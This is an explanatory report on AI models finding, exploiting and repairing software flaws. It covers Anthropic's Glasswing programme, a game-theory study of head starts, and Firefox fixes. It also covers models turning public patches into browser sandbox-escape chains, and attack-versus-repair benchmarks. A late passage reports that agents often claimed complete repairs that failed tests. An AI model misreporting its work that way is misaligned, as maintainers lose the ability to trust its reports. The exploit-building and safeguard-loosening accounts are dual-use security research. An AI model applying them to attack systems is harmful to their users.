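The first delay is in checking the possible flaws, where Anthropic says human review limits the pace. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 6,009 to be real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. It sent the other 3,225 reports without the outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them.

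Fixing flaws appears to be at least as serious a constraint as reviewing them. Maintainers had fixed only 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. If reviewers worked faster, most of the extra reports would join the maintainers' queue. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down.

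The 12 percent figure somewhat understates progress, because some reports are mistaken, some are recent, and maintainers don't always announce a fix. But the dashboard counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases the fix, even if users haven't installed it yet.

Businesses repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these were serious. Still, the comparison suggests that open-source repairs were limited mainly by how much time volunteers had to approve them, which early access to a better model does little to increase.

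Outsiders have also questioned the data. Nearly five months into Glasswing, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger of findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but the ledger showed only 202, along with 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

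In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. Both results could be accurate, because a contractor judges the flaw in the report, while a maintainer is more likely to know whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, called the data fishy and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. The number of fixes is probably the safest figure to rely on. Anthropic calls it a slow measure, but a more reliable one than the number of confirmed flaws.

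### From withholding to vetting

In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model before putting models of this class on general sale. In June it released a successor, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better on cyber benchmarks.

The safeguards include filters on requests and answers. These also hinder legitimate security work, because a request to test a company's defenses can look like a request to attack it. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals in its verification program use versions that block fewer requests. The program's October 2026 expansion covers Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into a tier called Specialized Access. Six months after the launch, security teams outside the original group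 could apply for access, and much of the remaining restriction came from the number of requests the filters blocked.

### How long should a head start last?

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate the best length for a defender's head start. They treat a model's release as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab first chooses how many weeks the defender has the new model before the attacker gets it. The attacker then has to find a flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the fix and work backwards from it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker and defender each attempt one step a week, and their chance of success depends on which model they have.

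For example, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a given flaw at 0.22 with Opus 4.6 and 0.31 with Mythos Preview, so the average wait falls from about 4.5 weeks to 3.2. Adding up the average waits for a single flaw, and ignoring exploits that attackers derive from fixes, gives these times:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Weeks until attacker has an exploit | Weeks until defender ships a fix |
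|---|---|---|
| Both (immediate release) | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Neither (embargo) | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Defender only (head start) | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The attacker has fewer steps to complete, so giving both sides the better model leaves the defender further behind than giving it to neither. If only the defender has it, the fix usually ships first. In the full game with two flaws, the lab does best by giving defenders a 24-week head start, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate release does. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of what the models can do, some head start was still the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of trials, depending on the pair of models.

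Much of this result follows from how the game defines the options. An embargo keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers. It can hardly be the best option, because a head start lasting the game's full 48 weeks would delay the lab just as long and leave the defender better equipped. A longer head start doesn't hurt the defender, so the only reason to end it is the lab's cost of waiting. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost and set it at 5 percent of the weekly damage from attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. The 24-week figure depends on this choice.

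The game has only one defender, who always gets the model, so it omits defenders without access, such as a hospital outside Glasswing. It also omits the harm from concentrating a capability in a few companies. In the game, attackers can't steal the model or get an equivalent from another developer before the head start ends. GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success from benchmark results while playing five different security experts. Because one model played all five, they may well share its mistakes, so the spread of their answers probably understates the uncertainty.

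Glasswing casts most doubt on the assumption that a better model speeds up every step of a repair. If Mythos Preview helps defenders find flaws but people still write and test fixes at the old pace, defenders need 11.8 weeks instead of 10.2 and lose their lead over attackers. Keeping the model from attackers still helps, because with it they would need only 7.1 weeks. But having the model saves defenders little more than one week, instead of three.

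### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Schneier on Security denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The best-known evidence comes from Aisle, the firm where Baloo works. According to Epoch AI, Aisle claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it, however. Anthropic had already published which programs the flaws were in and how they worked, so a tester could know where to have a model look. Mythos Preview had started with whole programs and a general instruction to look for flaws. A fair comparison would give each model the same program, tools and budget. It would also count how often each model reported flaws in sound code, because otherwise a model that called all code faulty would get a perfect score.

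The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a more realistic test. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl's code, but only one was genuine, and its severity was low. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found flaws any better than earlier tools had. However, curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and those earlier tools, which reportedly included several AI scanners, had already checked it. Mythos Preview may have had very little left to find, so the result is weak evidence about the model's ability.

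Comparisons that favor Mythos Preview aren't like for like either. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws while testing it on Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. Anthropic's crash test controls for effort better, because it ran each model once per entry point, but it compared Mythos Preview only with other Claude models.

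The skeptics are probably right that public models could have found many of the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues also say that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. This weakens the case for withholding a model for its ability to find flaws, and it means defenders outside Glasswing lost less than they might have. But it doesn't address Anthropic's main worry, which was about exploits. When Cheng and colleagues reported the ExploitBench results in May, only one model on the leaderboard besides Mythos Preview had run code of its choice, and it did so on 2 of the 41 flaws, with private tooling.

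Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Defenders without the model could still produce long lists of possible flaws, but they had to spend more time checking them.

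## Finding, fixing and exploiting flaws in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and enough staff to check its output. Firefox is therefore a good test of how much a strong defender can gain from such a model. It is also a good test of what attackers can gain, because Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can study a security fix as soon as it appears in the code.

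### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

Mozilla had tried searching for flaws with older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but got too many false alarms. In early 2026 Anthropic tried Opus 4.6 on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic says the model reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. Three researchers confirmed it, and the company sent Mozilla a report with a proposed fix. According to InfoQ (2026), Mozilla's engineers consider most AI-written bug reports garbage, but Anthropic's came with small test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate fixes, so the team could reproduce the problems quickly. The work led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

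Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the system the company's engineers built next. Many copies of a model run at once, each searching one file. The model can write and run tests, so it can check suspected flaws and drop those it cannot reproduce. Mozilla then removes duplicates, judges how serious each flaw is, and writes, reviews and tests a fix. The engineers first ran this system with Opus 4.6, and when they got Mythos Preview they only had to swap it in.

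Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning ordinary behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate and 11 low. One flaw that Mozilla has described from this period was 20 years old. In another, which closely resembles the FFmpeg flaw, a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed the space that Firefox had set aside for a number. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years.

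Mozilla credits better search methods as well as better models. Its engineers had already found many previously unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 once they had their own system.

Mozilla rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and rarely builds an exploit to check whether they can be exploited, so a highly rated flaw isn't necessarily enough for an attack. Firefox runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker generally needs to chain at least two flaws, one to run code inside the sandbox and another to escape it.

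More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, including those found by other means, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Few projects could do the same. According to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by June came from 281 projects, an average of fewer than six each. Maintainers had fixed only a few of these flaws. Models can draft fixes, but somebody still has to approve them. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it cannot guarantee a model-written fix is ready to merge just because the fix passes automated tests.

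### Are the flaws running out?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this work that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." The conclusion rests on the claim that the flaws are finite and defenders can now find them all, which The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

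The argument is that attackers had an advantage because automated tools missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. Attackers could spend months of an expert's time looking for a single flaw, while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. If a model can find whatever an expert can, finding flaws becomes easy for everyone and attackers lose that advantage. Mozilla says it has seen no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. It also says it has seen the model find no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds.

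However, Mozilla can only compare the model with flaws that somebody has found, so the comparison would not reveal flaws that both people and models miss. The fact that the flaws are finite also doesn't help much if programmers keep adding new ones. Mozilla planned to have models check each code change as it arrives, which would address this problem. It also warned that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply faster than anyone finds them.

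If Holley is right, repeated searches should eventually find fewer flaws. Mozilla's monthly fixes instead rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and then to 423 in April. But Mozilla was also searching harder and with better models, so the totals cannot show whether fewer flaws remained. In May, Mozilla wrote that it was pleased with its progress but had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. A fairer test would be to run the same model on the browser every few months, with the same budget, and count the new serious flaws it found.

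### Turning fixes into exploits

Even if Mozilla finds a flaw first, its users face a patch gap. A Firefox fix normally appears in the public code before Mozilla ships it in a release, and users then have to restart the browser to install it.

The time it took to turn a fix into an exploit used to give defenders some protection. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

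Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster models can build exploits for flaws whose fixes are already public. The Anthropic team chose 18 security fixes to the JavaScript engine in Firefox 148 and 149. The median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days. That is fast for the software industry, and Firefox downloads its own updates, so the researchers regarded Firefox as close to the best case for defenders.

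Each model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and a copy of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and couldn't see Mozilla's private bug reports or the maintainers' test for each fix. A model first had to crash the old engine without crashing the new one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from a file that web code shouldn't be able to reach. The table compares three of the six models.

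| Model | Fixes turned into a crash (of 18) | Fixes turned into an exploit (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. If an attacker had run the model as soon as Mozilla published that first fix, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. These times count only the fastest successful attempts, so an attacker would often wait longer. But Mythos Preview was more reliable than the other models. When the researchers gave it 50 attempts at each crash, it succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

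The test left out two difficult steps. The researchers had picked out the security fixes, whereas an attacker has to spot them among ordinary changes to Firefox's code. They also tested the JavaScript engine by itself, so the model never had to escape the browser's sandbox.

Even so, the study gives a rough measure of what withholding Mythos Preview achieved. Opus 4.8, which customers could buy, built a quarter as many exploits as Mythos Preview, and only after the researchers had switched off its safeguards. In June 2026, withholding the stronger model therefore denied attackers a substantial advantage, at least in building exploits.

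### Six Firefox releases and one Chrome failure

In the autumn, researchers at Epoch AI attempted a complete attack with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a web page that lets an attacker read files on a visitor's computer. The visitor only has to load the page in Firefox. The attacker could also steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep the visitor signed in to websites, which would be enough to impersonate the visitor on some services.

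According to a Russian press account, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the researchers built an environment for GLM-5.3 to work in, told it which version of Firefox to attack, and gave it access to the public code changes made since that version came out. The model had to work out for itself which changes fixed security flaws, choose the useful ones, and combine them into an attack that also escaped the sandbox.

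It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release.

Each of the six attacks combined flaws that already had public fixes (n-days) with one that nobody had published (a zero-day). GLM-5.3 used the zero-day to escape the sandbox, and the press account says the model rediscovered it every time. Mozilla fixed this flaw in Firefox 159.0 on October 27, after hearing from Epoch AI. Delivering the public fixes sooner would have removed only some of the links in each attack chain. Fixing the zero-day would have broken all six chains, at least until the model found another way out of the sandbox.

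The zero-day is also evidence about whether Firefox is running out of flaws. Six months after Mozilla's 271 fixes, an openly available model could still find a serious flaw that Mozilla had not fixed. Newer code may have introduced the flaw, or Mozilla's searches may have missed it.

The same result also suggests, more hopefully, that easy ways out of the sandbox had become scarce. If Firefox had contained just two such flaws, equally easy to find, six independent searches would all have found the same one only about 3 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, though, because copies of one model tend to look in the same places.

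The researchers could not do the same to Chrome, despite spending about $100,000, a hundred times the cost of one Firefox attack. The failure doesn't show that Chrome is safe from a better model, or from this one with a larger budget. It also doesn't show why the attack failed. Google might get fixes to users sooner, Chrome's sandbox might be harder to escape, or the browser might have had fewer flaws left.

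*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a smaller version of the model public information about two older Chrome flaws. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. This is compatible with the other Chrome result, because such an exploit is useful mainly against people who haven't updated. Together, the two results suggest that running the current version of a well-defended browser can make an attack thousands of times more expensive.

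A real attacker would need more than the exploit. Lambert points out that they still have to set up a malicious website and get people using a vulnerable version of Firefox to visit it before the fix reaches them. The attacker also has to avoid detection and find a use for what they steal. These steps take time and money, but Xiao and colleagues say that scarce expertise has historically limited exploit writing more than any other step. Criminals who already know how to lure people to a website could now get the exploit they lacked for about $1,000.

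By October, withholding Mythos Preview could no longer prevent this kind of attack, because anyone could download a model capable of attacking an up-to-date copy of Firefox. Withholding it may have delayed such attacks by some months, and Mozilla used those months well.

### Can software makers close the gap?

Each of the 423 fixes Mozilla released in April protected the people who installed it, but it also gave attackers a clue about how to attack anyone who hadn't. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 15 or 20 years, and attackers might never have found them without the fixes. Publishing was still clearly right for Firefox, because most copies update automatically, but the case for publishing fixes is weaker for software that people update by hand.

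The most obvious remedy is to release fixes faster. Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one. Suppose a fix becomes public just after one release and ships in the next, and an attacker takes two days to build an exploit. The exploit then works for about 28 days on a monthly schedule but only five on a weekly one, which should greatly reduce the number of victims. The attacker also has to keep building new exploits, but at $1,000 a week this costs only about $52,000 a year, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford.

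The six Firefox releases that Epoch AI attacked came out within about 40 days, so its attacks succeeded against a schedule close to the weekly one. If an attack takes 12 hours to build, Mozilla would have to test a fix and get it to users within that time to prevent the attack. A mistake made in that hurry could break the browser for many of Firefox's 200 million users.

Faster releases do even less for organizations that are slow to install them. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, reports that in the attack on PaperCut's print-management software, a single operator used a cheap open-weight model to exploit two flaws that had been public for four days. The operator broke into 395 organizations, about half of them schools. Even a fix released on the first day would not have protected a school that took a week to install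 it.

Mozilla could also delay publishing code changes until the release that contains them. It already keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, but this has limited value, since Anthropic's models built their exploits without those reports. Hiding the code changes would do more, because attackers could no longer see a fix before users can install it. However, outside developers would be unable to review or test security fixes before release, and Mozilla would also have to keep the fixes out of its public test versions, because attackers can compare those versions to find the changes.

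A flaw also stops being secret on the day its fix is released. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but attackers can compare the program before and after an update. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, all more recent than the models' training data. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model built any. Even Microsoft's automated update service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11.

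Delaying publication would help people who update immediately but do little for everyone else. The delay is probably worth the loss of outside review for a browser that updates itself. It is harder to justify for a library like FFmpeg, whose fixes take longer to reach users.

A third remedy, recommended in the Russian account of Epoch AI's test, is for software makers to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. If the public code reveals both a way into the sandbox and a way out of it, an attacker can build a complete attack from fixes that users don't have yet. Spacing the fixes out prevents this but leaves one flaw open for longer, which is dangerous if somebody has already found it. It also wouldn't have stopped the attacks on Firefox, because GLM-5.3 found its own way out of the sandbox.

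Changing the browser's design is slower but looks more promising. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain objects in its most privileged process. Mozilla made those objects read-only by default instead of fixing each case separately. Its engineers later found in the logs of their AI searches that the models had often tried this kind of attack and failed. A change like this can block flaws that nobody has found yet, and it gives attackers much less to work from than a one-line fix does.

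Xiao and colleagues likewise recommend rewriting critical parts of programs in memory-safe languages and adding protections that block whole classes of exploits. Mozilla helped develop Rust, one such language, and already uses it in Firefox, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

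## Whether models repair software as well as they attack it

Mozilla's repairs took more than 100 people, and few software projects have that many. For other defenders to catch up with attackers, models will have to do much of the repair work, and do it well enough that a busy volunteer can safely approve the result.

An exploit needs only one route to a flaw, but a repair must block every route and leave the program working. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, could be triggered by a video frame with 65,536 slices. Rejecting only the video file in the bug report would have stopped one attack and no others, while rejecting every frame with more than one slice would have stopped them all but made FFmpeg refuse many ordinary videos.

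Models are not necessarily worse at repair than at attack. An exploit may have to get past several layers of protection, while some repairs change a single line of code.

### Five programs with no published answers

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had models both attack and repair the same flaws. Many such tests use published flaws, whose fixes a model may have seen in training. Heldt and colleagues instead built five test environments around flaws with no public solution. Four use flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately and the software's makers had not yet fixed. The fifth uses a protocol variant they created for the test.

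The researchers tested seven systems, each consisting of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and allowed up to three hours per task. One version of each task gave only basic instructions, and the other added hints about where in the source code to look. The researchers scored both attacks and repairs from 0 to 1 using fixed tests they had written, so no model judged the results. A repair also had to preserve what the program did.

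| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores were higher in three. The two tasks are scored differently, so the size of a gap doesn't show how much better the models are at one of them. Scores of zero are easier to interpret. In environments C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair, even with hints, although some attacks on the same flaws at least partly succeeded.

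A system can also appear to favor defense only because it attacks badly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were about equally good at repair, scoring 0.23 and 0.22, but Sol scored 0.13 for attack and Opus 5 scored 0.60. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had the best repair score, 0.32, and attacked about as well as Opus 5. Defenders without access to the best closed models could therefore download a model that, on these tasks, repaired software at least as well as the closed models tested, but attackers could download it too. Heldt and colleagues did not test any of the Mythos models.

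Models did better at repair than at attack when the flaw was in a program's cryptography. In two further environments of this kind, repair scores were higher by 0.60 and 0.20. On one group of tasks involving weak cryptographic algorithms, six systems averaged 0 for attack and 0.75 for repair. This is probably because the defender can replace a weak algorithm with a standard one, while the attacker has to break it.

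*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found a similar pattern in 21 short programs, each with one well-known type of flaw. Models repaired 77 percent of the flaws overall, and the best model repaired 90 percent. The models were most reliable where a library already offered one correct replacement, such as a strong method for storing passwords. Because the programs were so small and the flaws so familiar, the same models would probably repair a smaller share of the flaws in a browser or an operating system.

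### Attack and repair on 209 known flaws

Heldt and colleagues also compared three older systems on 209 published flaws, all of them mistakes in how a program handles memory.

| Model | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were better at attacking software than repairing it, by margins too large to be easily explained by chance. GPT-5.3-Codex was better at repair, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

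The two OpenAI models differ by 40 attacks but only three repairs. GPT-5.5 is newer, so most of the improvement was in offense. If that pattern held, defenders would fall further behind with each new generation. However, this is a single pair of models, and GPT-5.3-Codex was built specifically for programming, which may have made it unusually good at repair for its time.

Both standards were low. An attack counted if it visibly triggered the flaw, which is far short of the exploits that models built for Firefox. A repair counted if the patched program compiled and the signs of the attack disappeared, even if a different attack would still have worked.

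Whether a model repaired flaws as well as it attacked them depended heavily on the type of flaw. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 "use after free" flaws but repaired only 11. In such a flaw, a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it. The two steps can be in distant parts of the code, so a repairer has to understand how long every part of the program needs that memory. An attacker only has to make the two steps happen in the wrong order. An out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes past the end of a table, is often easier to fix because the repairer can add a check just before the write. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 29 of 30 such flaws and successfully attacked 23.

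### When another exploit still works

A patch can stop the original exploit and still leave the flaw open to another. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals during defensive work in which the first exploit no longer worked and the code stayed the same between tests. In 92 of them, about 18 percent, at least one other exploit still succeeded.

That isn't the failure rate of finished repairs, because some intervals captured work in progress. Many intervals also came from the same sessions, so they aren't independent. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers could count only the exploits they tried, and a determined attacker might have found more. Even a modest failure rate would matter. In the earlier illustration, if one fix in five left another way in, the average machine would have about 36 usable flaws after a nearly perfect search, instead of 21.

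In another experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns on the same program, and the attacker could read the defender's changes, much as anyone can read a fix to open-source software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, but a repair that broke the program or failed to compile also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one, a patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it.

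The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs, so a maintainer can't safely approve a patch just because the model that wrote it says it works. In 9 of 12 cases where an agent claimed a complete repair in one of the nonpublic environments, the repair got less than full marks on the tests. Giving GPT-6 Sol structured instructions for checking its work, instead of a generic request, improved its score in only one of nine comparisons and left it unchanged in the other eight.

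Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, so their five environments are not a representative sample. They also tested models working alone. A maintainer who rejected bad patches would get better results, but many maintainers don't have time to do this. Nobody installed the repairs on users' machines, so the study leaves out the delays after a good patch is written.

### From a contest to everyday repair

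Automatic repair was already fairly capable before these models appeared. In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code, without human help, for flaws the organizers had planted in real programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), up from 37 percent found and 25 percent patched in the semifinal a year earlier.

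The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but tasks also included proving that a flaw existed and assessing reports, so the figure isn't the cost of a patch alone.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for the Java programs and none for those in C, the language of FFmpeg and most of Linux. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the systems would do worse on real flaws than they did on planted ones.

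DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for fixing important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports. By its developers' own count, FuzzingBrain, apparently the system of one of the finalist teams, has found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them, or 58 percent. Maintainers have fixed 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic has reported. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic has reported more than seven flaws per project, across 680 projects, while FuzzingBrain found between two and three. The flaws FuzzingBrain found may also have been easier to fix.

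Writing a patch is often a small part of the delay. The contest systems needed 45 minutes, but serious flaws reported by Anthropic took an average of two weeks to patch, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The difference comes partly from harder flaws and partly from the time human review takes.

Companies that employ their own developers are better able to speed up repairs. Anthropic says that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Many of their customers may struggle to keep up. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of more than 80 American security leaders by Echo, a company that sells software security. In it, 37 percent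 said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was that they detected more flaws than they could fix.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

Tests can show that a patch stops the attacks somebody tried, but not that it stops every attack. A 100-byte input has more than 10^240 possible values, so no tester can try them all. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program meets a stated specification for every input the specification covers.

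Suppose a program looks up entry *i* in a table with *n* entries, and the specification might require that it never read outside the table. A proof of this must show that *i* is at least 0 and less than *n* on every path through the code that leads to the lookup. If one path lacks the necessary check, the proof can't be completed, and the gap shows where the code may be flawed.

A separate program then checks each step of the proof, so people don't have to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it, as long as they trust the checker and agree with the specification. This makes the method attractive for code written by AI.

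In October 2026 Anthropic described a large trial with Theorem, a verification company. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests for particular entry points in open-source libraries into specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs.

The work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, a combination a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. Unlike the tests by Heldt and colleagues, these proofs offer assurance that no other input will cause the same kind of failure.

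But a proof guarantees only what the specification states. A program that rejected every input would never crash, so a proof that a program can't crash doesn't show that it still does its job. The proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most phones and personal computers use other processors, so they don't run the machine code that the proofs cover.

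Many attacks don't need a crash either. Anthropic found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component built into chips, that could let the chip run firmware nobody had verified. This is a logic bug, in which the program runs without crashing but breaks a rule it should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 past logic bugs. Mythos 5 found 11 when it reviewed the source code without being told the rules, and 20 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke.

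Supplying the rule also tells the model roughly what to look for, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. It still suggests that much of the difficulty is working out what a program is supposed to do, which is also a problem for whoever writes a specification. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), which reports on AI agents that write proven code at scale, calls auditing specifications the most prominent remaining challenge. If a model writes both the program and the specification, it can misunderstand the program's purpose in the same way in both, and the proof will still pass.

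Formally verified software can also fail because of a bug in a component it relies on. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a bug in an internal component of libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, that made the library produce wrong results. It accuses Cryspen, which develops libcrux, of playing down the problem by placing it in a lower layer, though the bug did users the same damage whichever layer it was in. A week later, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers should state exactly what they have verified and what they assume, and that the company had begun revising its documentation to do so.

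### What verification costs

Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that experts can verify a program by hand, but that it takes years. Startups such as &Truth hope AI will cut this to hours or days.

Anthropic's trial suggests that models can now do much of the work of verifying software, but a typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, and the whole set to about 180 million. The computing needed to produce and check these proofs costs money, and a change to the program can require a new proof. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make verifying critical components much cheaper.

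*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that 70 percent of security vulnerabilities are memory errors, so even proving only that code has no memory errors could prevent many attacks. It also warns that people may not adopt verified code once it exists.

For now, verification seems best suited to small, widely shared components that read untrusted data, such as libraries that decompress files or decode images, because one proof can protect many programs and the specification is fairly simple. It is much harder to specify everything a browser should do, let alone a hospital's records system.

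### Closing off code that nobody needs

Defenders can also make flaws harder to reach without finding them. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need to, and Claude reported nearly 500 issues. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, all 11 of the projects meant for logged-in users exposed code to people who had not logged in. In one project, a setting meant to delay an identity check had instead switched it off, and nobody noticed for 21 years.

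OpenSSH, a program administrators use to control computers remotely, let people who hadn't logged in reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. The program handled their data before checking whether the feature was on. Its developers changed this in version 10.6, which put about 20 percent of the code out of reach before login.

Preventing outsiders from reaching a piece of code can protect against flaws that no defender has found, as Mozilla's read-only objects in Firefox can. This also avoids some of the problems with AI-written repairs, since checking that outsiders can't reach the code is often easier than checking that the code is safe. It works less well for features that outsiders have to use, such as a browser's image decoder or a login process.

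Anthropic plans to add the method to a free scanning service for open-source projects. Maintainers will still have to decide which of its suggestions would break something their users depend on.

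## The PHP flaws of October 2026

By common estimates, about 70 percent of websites run on PHP, an open-source programming language. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let someone run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. Web servers have to accept requests from strangers, so their owners can block access to only some of the code. Within a day of the release, governments in Europe and Asia had taken websites offline.

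### A weakness nobody could use

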